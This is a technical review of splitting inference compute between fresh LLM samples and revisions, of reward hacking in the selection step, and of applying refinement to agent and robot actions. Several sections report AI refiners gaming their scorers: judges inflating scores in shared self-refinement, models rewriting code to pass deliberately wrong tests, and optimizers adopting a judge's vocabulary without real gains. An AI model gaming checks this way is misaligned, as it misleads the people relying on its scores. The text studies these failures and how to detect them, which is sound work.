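New information is probably the best reason to revise. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) had a language model write reward functions for training simulated agents. Refinement used measurements from earlier training runs to write the next function, while best-of-3 tested three independently written functions and kept the best. Both methods used the same total number of training episodes. Refinement scored 97.6% to best-of-3's 92.3% on one task and 86.7% to 60.1% on another, and the two tied on a third.

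The model must also be able to use the information. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) tested small programming models with up to eight attempts per task. Compared with starting over, showing a model its failed program with an uninformative message lowered the pass rate by 6.1 points at 1.5B parameters and 6.9 points at 3B. Replacing that message with real test results did not significantly improve the pass rate at any size. At 7B, fresh attempts and revision were about equally accurate, but revision with written reflection used 2.5 times as many output tokens.

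*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) found better results for repair with stronger models. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, three of four models did at least as well with up to five successive repairs, guided by error messages, as with five independent samples. The exception was an 8B model. Repair also used 11% to 54% fewer tokens, though some of this saving probably came from stopping early, which independent sampling can also do when a test is available. The two methods also used different sampling temperatures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

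Test results are less useful if the model has misunderstood the task. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) cites earlier work in which, for this reason, repeated repair did worse than repeated sampling on competitive programming. The model may interpret the problem differently when it generates a new sample.

Model size matters, but it isn't enough to decide how to divide the budget. Unaided revision gained little even for the reasoning models that Yang and colleagues tested, which are much newer than Mirzaei's. Problem difficulty may matter more. Wu and Raghunathan chose problems with a low $p$, where extra samples add coverage slowly and a useful critique can help more. In 2024, Snell and colleagues used predicted difficulty to divide compute between sampling and revision on math problems. Their idea is still useful, but their study predates current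 reasoning models and didn't count the compute used for selection.

### Pools that hold both samples and revisions

A system can sample first and then revise only some of the results. In *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026), the system draws 16 rough research ideas per topic, refines a chosen few, and can keep the others unrefined in the final set. For a single question, a reward model would pick one answer from all the drafts and revisions, as GLoRe did with one draft and two revisions.

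The scores can also guide which drafts to refine. A draft with a high score may need no work, and one with a very low score may be worth discarding. *Selective Regenerative Decoding* (2026) proves that refining promising but inadequate drafts can at least halve the number of samples needed to find an acceptable one, provided that refinement produces acceptable answers at least as often as direct sampling does. The proof measures savings only in samples. It also assumes that repeated attempts to refine a draft are independent, and this assumption is doubtful when so many revisions change nothing.

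Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, studied how refinement gets stuck. They call a set of answers an attractor if a method rarely leaves it after reaching it. Across 27 combinations of method, model and benchmark, 53.8% of runs reached an attractor within the first four rounds. One of the methods, recursive self-aggregation, got stuck especially early. It keeps a pool of 12 answers and writes each new answer after reading a random few from the previous round. With 60 attempts per question, refinement by a single model did not consistently cover more questions than independent sampling.

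Switching models at random helped the runs move away from wrong answers. A mixture of GPT OSS 120B and two weaker models covered 3.3 percentage points more questions than independent samples from the same mixture. In one test, coverage was highest when the strongest model wrote about 83% of the answers. But final accuracy was best without switching, because switching also moved runs away from right answers. These methods return an answer from the last round. A system that stores and scores every version could return to an earlier right answer, so it could benefit more from switching models.

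In a mixed pool, a draft and its revision are not independent votes, and an unchanged revision would count the same answer twice. Adaptive Replay Refinement avoids this by giving each draft and its revisions a single shared vote. A reward model needs to score identical copies only once.

The system also has to handle failed calls. In Yang and colleagues' programming test, models chose among three of their own programs and submitted 376 correct ones in 500 attempts. Keeping the first available program whenever the model failed to name a choice raised this to 437. Choosing by the published examples gave 453. At least one program was correct in 457 of the attempts. With revision, one model lost a correct program because its critique ran out of space and the final submission was empty. The draft should stay in the pool until a complete revision has replaced it.

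### Choose the mix on labeled examples

Until measurements show which split works better, fresh samples are the safer default for questions with short, comparable answers, particularly if the refiner has no new information. It makes sense to give revision a larger share of the budget when a test or search result shows what is wrong, or when a trained critic is paired with a generator that can use its feedback.

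1. Draw 8 to 16 independent outputs for each input in a labeled sample. Subsets of this pool show how best-of-n or voting would do with fewer outputs.
2. Revise several of the drafts for each input, and record $r$ and $h$ for the first revision and for later ones.
3. Record the full cost of every call, including critiques, scores and failed attempts, in the unit that limits the system. This may be dollars, FLOPs or seconds.
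4. Build several mixes with the same total cost, and run the actual reward model and acceptance rule on each. Compare the accuracy of the returned answers, not just coverage.
5. Include voting where answers can be counted, and one answer from a stronger model at a similar price.
6. Compare the best mixes separately for low-scoring and high-scoring drafts. If the best mix differs, let the draft's score decide whether to revise or resample.
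7. Test the final choice on new inputs, and repeat the test when the generator, refiner or prices change.

If calls use about the same amount of compute, a budget of eight calls could cover eight samples, four samples with two critiques and two revisions, or two samples with three critiques and three revisions. The last split needs a much better refiner because it starts from only two independent attempts. If waiting time is the limit, eight samples are the better choice because they can run in parallel.

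The number of rounds can usually be small. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, about half of the attainable gain came by the second attempt, regardless of the method used. A sensible first setting is therefore one revision per chosen draft, with a second only if the first changed the answer and the reward model accepted it. Any remaining compute goes to new samples.

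## Detect and limit reward hacking in the selection step

Every extra sample or revision is another chance for the reward model to overrate a bad output. The system is reward hacking if the scores (the proxy reward) keep rising while the quality people want (the true reward) falls or stays flat. This can happen without anyone intending it, because always taking the highest score tends to select outputs that the reward model overrates, and a refiner can produce such outputs much more often than plain sampling does.

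### The winning score is too high on average

If all candidates are equally good and their scores have independent errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, as in the margin rule, each score is right on average. The highest score, however, is too high on average, because it belongs to the candidate with the highest error. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the same thing happens whenever people choose the option with the highest estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

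If the errors have density $f$ and distribution function $F$, the highest of $n$ errors averages

$$\int v\,n\,F(v)^{n-1}f(v)\,dv,$$

as Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, derives. For normal errors this gives:

| Candidates | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average excess in the winner's score | 0.56σ | 0.85σ | 1.03σ | 1.54σ | 1.77σ | 2.51σ |

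The selected version's score exceeds its true value by less, on average, when candidates share errors or differ clearly in quality. For two equally good versions whose errors have a correlation $\rho$, the expected excess is $\sigma\sqrt{(1-\rho)/\pi}$, or 0.25σ at $\rho = 0.8$. For three candidates whose true values lie 1σ apart, it is 0.54σ, compared with 0.85σ when their true values are equal. The original article gave 0.22σ instead of 0.54σ, an error that Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.

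Because of the curse, a builder can't use the selection scores to tell whether selection works. The basic algorithm returns the draft unless the revision scores higher, so the average score of the returned outputs can't be lower than that of the drafts. Even if revision doesn't change quality, the average score rises by 0.56σ when the errors are independent. A builder has to grade the returned outputs with labels or with a scorer that wasn't used in the selection.

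The winner's curse can occur without reward hacking. If the reward model's errors are unrelated to content and all candidates come from the same generator, a better output is never less likely to win than a worse one, so best-of-n is on average at least as good as a single sample. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a simpler case in which a reward model adds the same constant to every score, which makes every score wrong but leaves the ranking perfect. Selection does damage when the reward model overrates a particular kind of bad output and the system finds or produces many outputs of that kind.

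### How far selection can move from the generator

Best-of-n can return an output only if the generator writes it in one of $n$ attempts, so the probability of returning any given output is at most $n$ times its probability in a single sample. If the reward model's mean squared error is $\varepsilon^2$ on the generator's outputs, it is therefore at most $n\varepsilon^2$ on the returned outputs, and the average error is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that the loss in true reward does grow roughly as $\sqrt{n}$ in the worst case.

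Researchers usually measure the shift by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For best-of-n, this divergence is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which grows from 0.19 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at $n = 2$ to 1.84 at $n = 16$ and 3.62 at $n = 100$. Many papers treated this formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that the true divergence can be lower. Their analysis assumes independent samples, a finite number of possible outputs and no tied scores. The formula is nearly exact when each output is so improbable that $n$ samples almost never include a repeat, as with long texts, but it can be far too high for short answers. With two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, however many samples the system draws.

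None of these limits covers a revision. Suppose the reward model scores a certain kind of text too highly, and the generator writes such a text once in a million attempts. Best-of-16 will return one with probability at most 16 in a million. A refiner might write one every time, for instance because a critique called for those features. Its outputs would then diverge from the generator's by at least $\log 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 13.8$ nats, and the reward model would accept them.

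Most refiners differ from the generator only in their prompt. Wahi notes that limiting a prompt's length doesn't usefully limit divergence, because one line of instructions can change a model's behavior a great deal. A large divergence isn't necessarily bad, since a refiner that turns wrong programs into right ones also moves far from the generator. Even a small shift can be harmful if it makes an already common mistake more common. Distance is a concern mainly because the reward model is less reliable on unfamiliar text. Pan, Liang and Lin add that even minor rewording can change a score substantially.

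### When more selection lowers the true reward

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied reward hacking without having people grade every output. They treated one reward model's score as the true reward and trained other reward models on its preferences. As they selected more strongly for high scores from the trained models, the first model's score rose and then fell. Their models are long out of date, but newer experiments still use this design.

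Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, consider selection methods with an adjustable strength, such as the $n$ in best-of-n, where more strength raises both the average score and the divergence from the generator. Reward hacking occurs if, beyond some strength, the true reward is lower than it was at that strength. They call the strength where this decline starts the hacking threshold.

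One of their examples describes each output by its score percentile $u$, the share of the generator's outputs that score lower. The true reward is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, scaled so that its maximum is 1. It peaks at the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the very top, where the reward model is completely wrong. Their formula for the average true reward gives:

| Samples | Average score percentile | Average true reward |
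|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 67 | 0.32 |
| 12 | 92 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 99.9 | 0.03 |

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that the average true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They tell these four regimes apart by whether the true reward rises or falls at each end of the score range.

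| Regime | True reward as scores rise | Effect of stronger selection |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises | Helps |
| Reward hacking | Rises, then falls | Helps, then harms |
| Reward grokking | Falls, then rises | Harms, then helps |
| Immediate decline | Falls | Harms |

The theorem is too general as stated, because it allows any bounded true reward. Suppose outputs are right if their score percentile lies between 30 and 90 or in the top 0.1%, and wrong otherwise. The accuracy of best-of-n is then $0.9^n - 0.3^n + 1 - 0.999^n$. It rises from 60% for one sample to 72% for two, falls to 5% for 50 and rises again to 63% for 1,000, so it has two turning points. The proof fails because it applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with $n$. The conclusion still holds for best-of-n if the true reward has at most one turning point as the score rises. A builder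 who hasn't checked this should measure the whole range of settings instead of stopping at the first peak.

Reward hacking is hard to produce with only two samples. Going from one sample to best-of-2 changes the average true reward by twice the covariance between true reward and score percentile. It therefore lowers that average only if higher scores tend to go with lower quality across all of the generator's outputs. A flaw confined to the top 1% of scores is rarely enough to cause this.

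A single revision can do much more damage. In the example above, a refiner whose revisions all score at the 99.9th percentile gets a true reward of 0.03, about the same as best-of-1,000. The selection step accepts nearly all of these revisions because they outscore their drafts. The number of candidates is therefore a poor measure of risk when a refiner writes some of them.

### Hedged and pessimistic selection

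Hedging means relying less on the scores than ordinary best-of-n, which always picks the highest-scoring output. Soft best-of-n picks output $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda v_i}$, where $v_i$ is its score. At $\lambda = 0$ all outputs are equally likely, and as $\lambda$ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which generates one output plus a random number of others, with that number drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, and returns the highest-scoring one. The average number of samples can be set to any value, including values between 1 and 2. For evenly spread scores, the method comes within 0.007 nats of the smallest divergence possible at the same average score. The drawback is that the number of samples varies from query to query.

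Their tuning algorithm, HedgeTune, needs a sample of outputs with both proxy and true rewards. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles and finds the setting at which the average true reward stops changing. For best-of-n, this means solving

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0,$$

where $r(u)$ is the true reward at percentile $u$. In the example above, the solution is $n = \sqrt{156} \approx 12.5$. The equation can't tell a peak from a low point, however, and in the reward grokking regime it finds the worst setting. With the same labels, a builder can compute the average true reward at many settings and pick the best, which avoids this problem.

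In one experiment, the researchers generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and reversed the proxy's ranking at the top of its range. Even with only the top 5% reversed, tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% higher true reward than best-of-n once there were about 50 samples or more. A more realistic test followed Gao's design, with 800 prompts, 12,600 responses to each and small proxies trained on another reward model's preferences. Hacking was worse when the proxies had less training data or when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Soft best-of-n with a tuned $\lambda$ reached the same peak reward as best-of-n, then stayed almost level as the number of samples increased. In some runs the proxy was misleading from the start, and the best setting was to ignore it. These results are good evidence for tuning the strength of selection, but the proxies had only 44 million parameters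 and none of the outputs were revisions.

Huang and colleagues take a more cautious approach with an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism.

1. Draw $N$ outputs from the generator and score them.
2. Find the cutoff at which the amounts by which outputs exceed it, counting lower-scoring outputs as zero, average $\beta$.
3. Go through the outputs and accept each with a probability proportional to its lead over the cutoff.
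4. Return the first accepted output, or a further sample if none is accepted.

A larger $\beta$ lowers the cutoff and gives ordinary outputs a better chance of being selected. A fixed $\beta$ limits how much the method can raise any output's probability, and this limit doesn't grow with $N$. Huang and colleagues prove that the method's guarantee therefore doesn't get worse with more samples, whereas best-of-n's does.

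They compared the two methods on GSM8K with Phi-3-Mini as the generator and up to 8,192 samples per problem. The figures are percentage changes in accuracy relative to a single sample.

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimism, best β |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.61 | +0.87 |
| Gemma-RM, 2B | +4.10 | +5.61 |
| Llama-RM, 3B | +12.12 | +12.03 |
| ArmoRM, 7B | +13.12 | +12.44 |

Pessimism prevented the loss with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the two strongest. Replacing the weakest reward model helped much more than changing the selection rule. The comparison somewhat favors pessimism because the researchers tuned $\beta$ but fixed the number of samples for best-of-n.

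Neither method transfers directly to one draft and one revision. Huang and colleagues' guarantee depends on the reward model's error on the generator's outputs, which may not predict its error on the refiner's. Randomizing between a single pair also can't beat the best fixed rule, because at any given score difference the revision is either better on average or it isn't, and sometimes returning the other version only lowers quality. The margin rule is the simpler way to hedge. If labeled pairs show that very large score gains are unreliable, the rule can also require a second scorer to confirm revisions whose gains exceed an upper limit.

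### When the refiner learns what the scorer favors

The judge's feedback may cause errors that favor revisions. If a judge scores confident wording as sound reasoning, its critique will lead the refiner to write more confidently, and the judge will then give the revision a higher score. A refiner built on the same model may have the same bias even without reading a critique.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports reward hacking in the revision of college application essays. GPT-3.5 played both judge and author. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 against a rubric and suggested changes, and the author rewrote it. The researchers repeated this for 23 essays, varying how many earlier rounds each role could see. Three people graded every version without seeing the conversation that produced it.

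The judge's scores climbed well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Human scores rose steadily only for grammar. On the other parts of the rubric, they leveled off after one revision or declined in later ones.

A second copy of the judge, with the same rubric but no access to the conversation, gave scores close to those of the human graders. The problem therefore depended on the history that author and judge shared, not simply on GPT-3.5 being a bad judge of essays. When author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds, the gap between the judge's scores and the humans' was no longer statistically significant, even though one of them then had more history to read.

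GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and the human scores improved in later rounds. Both models are old and 23 essays is a small sample, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current systems. The experiment also had no selection step, since every revision became the next draft. But it suggests that a judge should score the two versions in a fresh context, without the critique or the earlier rounds.

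*COBALT* (2026) gave models incorrect test cases as feedback on their programs. Even the latest models often changed their code to satisfy the wrong tests, and training on such cases removed only some of this behavior. An executable check therefore doesn't protect against reward hacking if the check is wrong and the refiner can see it.

Wahi describes a similar failure in a production system that rewrites its own prompts. One rewrite adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the share of explanations the judge approved rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not improve.

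Using the same model to write the feedback and choose between the original and the revision doesn't always lead to reward hacking. UCoE does this for a single round, and a separate grader still preferred most of the revisions it accepted. The risk grows with each round in which the refiner can respond to the same scorer.

### Signs of reward hacking

Each warning sign can also have a harmless cause, so it needs a comparison.

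| Sign | What to compare | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Scores rise but held-out labels don't | Labels for drafts and returned outputs on the same queries | Too few labels to detect a gain |
| Accepted revisions keep getting longer | Accepted and rejected revisions of similar drafts | The drafts were incomplete |
| The system accepts nearly every revision | Acceptance where draft and revision are both right | The refiner rarely makes anything worse |
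| The judge scores higher than a fresh copy of itself | The same text with and without the conversation | The conversation contains facts the judge needs |

Held-out labels are the most direct test for reward hacking. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, raises a warning when the pass rate rises on the cases used for improvement but stays level or falls on held-out cases. The refiner and the people tuning it must not see the held-out cases. A level pass rate on a small set is weak evidence. Rerunning Wahi's suites of 9 to 100 cases unchanged typically moved the result by up to one case. A warning should therefore lead to more labeling before anyone removes the refiner.

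The natural baseline for the acceptance rate is 50%, which is how often a second independent sample would outscore the first if there were no ties. A good refiner should exceed 50% overall. But when both versions are correct and the revision isn't a copy, there is often little reason to prefer either, so an acceptance rate of 95% on those pairs suggests that the reward model is responding to something other than correctness, such as length or tone.

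Length is easy to monitor, but monitoring length alone isn't enough. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained against a small judge learned to write overlong replies, repeat recent dialogue and ask needless questions. When the researchers added a reward based on length, the models raised their scores in other ways. These results come from training, but a refiner under a strict length limit could likewise switch to flattery or false precision.

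Wahi also plants "canary" cases that a system can pass only by cheating, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating. Someone building a programming system could include a few tasks with deliberately wrong unit tests. If revisions start passing these tests, the refiner is writing code to fit the tests instead of the task.

### Remedies and their costs

The best-supported remedy is to use a scorer whose feedback the refiner never receives. The fresh copy of GPT-3.5 gave scores that stayed close to those of the human graders, and the tricks learned in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was not used in training. If the refiner needs a critique, one model can write it and another, preferably from a different family, can choose between the versions. This requires an extra model and a separate reading of both versions. The protection weakens if developers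 keep adjusting the refiner to raise its scores from that second model, so the final evaluation needs labels from a different source.

Several reward models can score each version together. If $m$ models have errors of standard deviation $\sigma$ and a correlation of $\kappa$ with one another, the error of their average has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\kappa + \frac{1-\kappa}{m}}.$$

With $\kappa = 0.5$, averaging four models reduces it to 0.79σ, and no number of models gets it below 0.71σ. Consistent with this, Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. A more cautious system can use the lowest score instead of the average, so that a revision must score well on every model, but this will also block more repairs. An ensemble needs one scoring pass per model and version, which takes little compute for ordinary reward models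 but not for judges that write out their reasons.

Limiting the number of rounds saves compute. The essay experiment supports stopping after one revision when a judge is the only measure of quality. More rounds make sense when each one brings new and reliable information, as in the search for Lean proofs, where the compiler determines whether a proof is accepted. Wahi's system allows three attempts per rejection and then restores the last good version. Its optimizer keeps earlier objections in context between attempts, which helps it fix them but, as Wahi acknowledges, can also teach it to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task. Starting each attempt in a new context would prevent this, but the optimizer might repeat old mistakes.

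The experiments described above support hedged selection only for independent samples. It needs true-reward labels for calibration and sometimes returns the lower-scoring output when the higher-scoring one was better. For a draft and a revision, a margin set on recent labeled pairs also limits reward hacking. Over several rounds, TAME's anchors can stop gradual losses, but only in the categories they measure.

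Fixed checks should be able to overrule the judge. Wahi's system rejects any change that fails a mechanical check, regardless of the judge's verdict. The need for this became clear when an early prototype replaced a judge's entire grading rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without any ratings, the software filled in a 3 for each, and the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's real ratings. If the revision's score is missing or unreadable, the selection step should keep the draft and never fill in a default score.

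When a warning is confirmed, the builder should use newly labeled pairs to check whether the selector still beats the better fixed policy. If it doesn't, the system should use that policy until a new scorer passes the same test. Raising the margin can correct a constant bias toward revisions, but it won't stop a refiner that has learned to push its scores past any margin.

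## Apply the method to the actions of agents and robots

An agent works toward a goal through a series of actions. A customer service program may look up a booking, ask for a date and change a flight, while a robot arm makes hundreds of small movements to stack two bowls. The generator in such a system, called a policy, proposes the next action from the current state, meaning everything the agent has observed and done so far. As with text, a refiner can revise that action and a reward model can score both versions.

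Choosing between two actions is harder than choosing between two finished answers. An action's value depends on what happens after it, one mistake can lead to others, and the surroundings may change while the agent is deciding. The agent also may not be able to undo an action. Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Natural Language Actor-Critic* that self-correction methods such as Reflexion rely on undoing earlier actions. An agent with only one attempt has to catch a mistake before acting, and a model like Agent-RRM can't help it do that because it scores a whole attempt only after it ends.

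### Score an action by what follows it

Suppose the agent receives a reward $r_t$ at step $t$. Its return is the sum of all rewards from that step on,

$$r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2\, r_{t+2} + \dots,$$

where the discount $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and makes early rewards count more. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the average return from state $s$ when the policy $\pi$ chooses every action. The score $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the average return when the agent first takes action $a$ and $\pi$ chooses every later action. An ideal selector accepts a revised action $a_1$ over the draft $a_0$ when $Q^\pi(s,a_1)$ is higher than $Q^\pi(s,a_0)$.

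For example, suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for delivering a glass. A quick grasp delivers it in 3 steps but succeeds only 70% of the time, while a careful grasp takes 10 steps and succeeds 90% of the time. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the quick grasp scores $0.7 \times 0.99^3 = 0.68$ and the careful grasp scores $0.9 \times 0.99^{10} = 0.81$. A reward model that scored only how close the glass was after 3 steps would wrongly favor the quick grasp.

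The score also depends on the policy that acts next. A risky grasp may be fine for a policy that recovers well from slips but a bad choice for one that doesn't. This is another reason to retest the reward model after replacing the generator.

Predicting returns is difficult. Hong and colleagues tested this on τ-bench, where a language model handles customer requests by talking to a simulated user and changing a database. A reward model trained to predict the final result from each action explained 41% of the variance in results on retail tasks and 28% on airline tasks. Some of the unexplained variance comes from luck in later steps, which no scorer could predict. As with scores for text, part of the explained variance probably reflects only how easy each request is.

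### How mistakes add up over 20 steps

Suppose that a task takes 20 steps, that any wrong action makes it fail, and that mistakes are independent. A policy that picks the right action 95% of the time completes only $0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$ of its tasks. Suppose also that a refiner repairs a wrong action at 3% of steps and spoils a right one at 2%, and that a reward model accepts 80% of the repairs and 25% of the harmful changes.

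| Rule | Right actions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep the draft | 95.0% | 36% |
| Always revise | 96.0% | 44% |
| Select with the reward model | 96.9% | 53% |
| Oracle | 98.0% | 67% |

Raising the success rate of each step by 1.9 percentage points raises the task completion rate by 17 points. Losses compound in the same way. If the refiner repaired 2% of steps and harmed 3%, an agent that always used the revision would complete only 29% of tasks.

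In real tasks, an agent can often recover from a mistake. If it recovers from half of its mistakes, a 5% mistake rate does as much damage as a 2.5% rate with no recovery, and the policy completes 60% of its tasks. But a mistake can also do more damage in a real task, because it may leave the agent in a situation that neither the policy nor the reward model has seen before.

### Score the original and refined actions together

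*RoVer* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a selection step for robot arms. The policies are mostly vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Each action is six numbers for the change in the hand's position and rotation, plus a gripper command.

1. The policy proposes several actions.
2. A small reward model predicts the direction in which each proposed movement should change.
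3. The system samples further actions along those directions.
4. The reward model scores all the actions, including the original proposals, and the robot executes the one with the highest score.

To train the reward model, Dai and colleagues added noise to an action from a human demonstration. They generated one action on the side of the noisy action nearer the demonstration and another on the far side, and trained the model to prefer the nearer one. Its score therefore measures similarity to the demonstrator's action, which is only a stand-in for $Q$. For example, an equally good grasp from the other side of a cup would get a low score.

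On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot has to complete five tasks in a row, the results show how small gains build up. These are the percentages of sequences in which a policy called Dita got at least that far:

| Tasks completed in a row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dita alone | 94.5 | 82.5 | 72.8 | 61.3 | 50.0 |
| Dita with RoVer | 94.8 | 83.2 | 76.8 | 70.0 | 59.2 |

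RoVer barely changed the success rate on the first task but raised the share of sequences completed in full by 9.2 points. The average number of tasks completed in a row rose from 3.61 to 3.84 for Dita, from 3.19 to 3.33 for an older policy, GR-1, and from 4.01 to 4.12 for a stronger one, MoDE. These are the best results over several candidate budgets, so they somewhat overstate the gains. With the same number of candidates, moving actions in the predicted direction worked better than adding random noise for GR-1 and Dita.

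The gains for MoDE were less consistent. MoDE plans a short series of movements, called a chunk, but RoVer scores only the first movement before the robot executes the whole chunk. For policies that plan in chunks, the reward model should score the entire chunk.

On a real robot arm, successes rose from 51 to 62 of 70 trials (72.9% to 88.6%). Eight of the 11 additional successes came when the objects were in positions that the training data did not cover. With 10 trials per condition, the gain for any single task is uncertain, but the success rate did not fall in any of the seven conditions.

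### Sample several actions and verify each one

VEGAS, the system in *Think Twice, Act Once* (Singhi, Bialas and colleagues, 2026), applies best-of-n at every step of a household task, without a refiner. Each action is a command, such as to pick up an apple. The policy samples 16 actions, each with its reasoning. A verifier then writes five assessments of each action, each ending in yes or no. The agent executes the action with the highest share of yes verdicts.

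The verifier needed special training. Singhi and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 plant mistakes in successful runs, such as fetching the wrong object or trying to switch on a microwave without opening or closing it as required, and explain each one. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on these examples and compared it with the same model before fine-tuning.

| Selection | LangR | EB-ALFRED |
|---|---|---|
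| Policy's most likely action | 65% | 44% |
| Best of 16, untrained verifier | 64% | 44% |
| Best of 16, trained verifier | 71% | 49% |

Both benchmarks test household tasks that differ from the training tasks. Sampling 16 actions did not improve results until the verifier could distinguish good actions from bad ones. The trained verifier also raised the success rate of a 72-billion-parameter policy from 30% to 38%, although the verifier was not trained with that policy.

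Removing the camera image from the verifier's input made no difference on LangR and lowered success on EB-ALFRED by only 1.5 points. Singhi and colleagues suggest that the policy's written reasoning, which describes the scene, provides enough information for the verifier. Omitting the image saves computation, but a verifier that relies on this description will probably accept an action based on a misperceived object.

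Averaging five verdicts allows only six different scores, so ties among 16 actions are likely. To add a draft to such a system, a builder could put the policy's most likely action in the pool and return it whenever it ties for the highest score.

### Execute the refinement without a second check

Several systems refine an action and execute the result without comparing it with the original. *EVE* (Ali, Patlin and colleagues, 2025) uses general vision-language models to steer a robot policy without training the policy or the verifiers.

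1. A failure detector measures how much the policy's successive plans disagree. If they agree, the robot executes the policy's action.
2. If they disagree, one verifier looks at five of the policy's possible paths drawn on the camera image and picks one. Another verifier picks a correction from a fixed list, such as nudging the hand to the left.
3. The system averages the two suggestions.
4. The policy generates its action again. It does this by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps, and at each step the system pulls the action toward the average.

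On seven simulated tasks, EVE raised the success rate of the policy π0 from 67.1% to 72.2%. In a separate test, executing the verifiers' suggestion directly caused a large drop in success, so the policy's own tendencies provide some protection against bad suggestions. Success also fell sharply when steering toward the suggestion was stronger or weaker than the best setting. On six longer household tasks, the effect ranged from a gain of 2.18 points to a loss of 0.42. With 1,008 runs per task, 2 points is only about one standard error if the steered and unsteered runs were independent.

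PReFlow selects first and refines afterwards. Ha, Lee and Park (2026), in *Diffusion Policy Improvement with Proposal-Conditioned Refinement Flows*, start from a policy that imitates recorded behavior. It proposes up to eight actions, and a learned estimate of $Q$, called the critic in this field although it gives a number instead of a comment, picks the best. A refiner then adds a change to the chosen action, and the agent executes the result. The refiner learns to maximize

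$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,\tilde a)\big] - \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_a(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(a,\delta^2 I)\big),$$

where $a$ is the selected action, $\tilde a$ the refined one and $\pi_a$ the distribution of refined actions. The second term is a penalty for straying from a bell curve of width $\delta$ centered on $a$. This limits how far the refiner can move toward actions that $Q$ overrates, but it limits the refiner in general and can't reject an individual bad refinement.

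Across 50 simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, PReFlow succeeded 53% of the time after training on recorded data and 91% after further practice in the environment. The closest competitor reached 48% and then 90%. In four groups of tasks, executing a single unrefined proposal succeeded 2% to 4% of the time, and refining it raised this to between 54% and 79%. Selecting among four proposals before refinement added another 21.8 percentage points in one group, 9.4 in a second and almost nothing in a third. The original policy succeeded so rarely that refinement could hardly reduce its successes, but with a stronger policy, unchecked refinement could turn more successes into failures.

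Ha and colleagues also tested SPAR, an earlier method that includes the missing check. SPAR generates ten refined actions and executes the best only if a cautious estimate of its value exceeds that of the original. In one group of tasks, this raised success from 48% to 60%, compared with 82% for PReFlow. The two methods use different policies and critics, so the comparison doesn't show whether the check helped or hurt.

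*Judge, Then Drive* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies written critiques to driving. Its system, CriticVLA, drafts a path and a speed profile. The same model then marks each of six kinds of risk, including collisions and traffic lights, as true or false and writes an instruction, such as to slow from 7.4 to 3.5 meters per second. It uses this critique to rewrite the plan, and the car follows the new plan.

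CriticVLA completed 73.33% of the routes on Bench2Drive, a simulated driving test, compared with 70.6% for its drafts alone and 71.06% when it revised them without a written critique. Its training data included correct plans that the refiner should leave unchanged, while the training data for GLoRe's refiners had no such examples.

On 44 hard routes, the number completed rose from 27 to 32 after one revision and 33 after two, then fell to 31 after three. An acceptance rule might have prevented some of the late losses. Degrading the first plan with increasing amounts of noise also lowered success after one revision, from 72.73% to 70.45% and then 62.79%.

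They use their theory to explain this, estimating that the refiner closes about 10% of the gap between the draft and the best possible plan when the plans are like those in its training data. If the best plan is worth 1, a draft worth 0.7 improves to 0.73, and one worth 0.2 improves only to 0.28.

Natural Language Actor-Critic refines actions during training. A language model predicts in words what is likely to follow an action and writes an evaluation based on that prediction. The same model then rewrites the action, and training makes the rewritten action more likely without checking that it is better than the original. The finished agent produces one action per step, with no refinement or selection.

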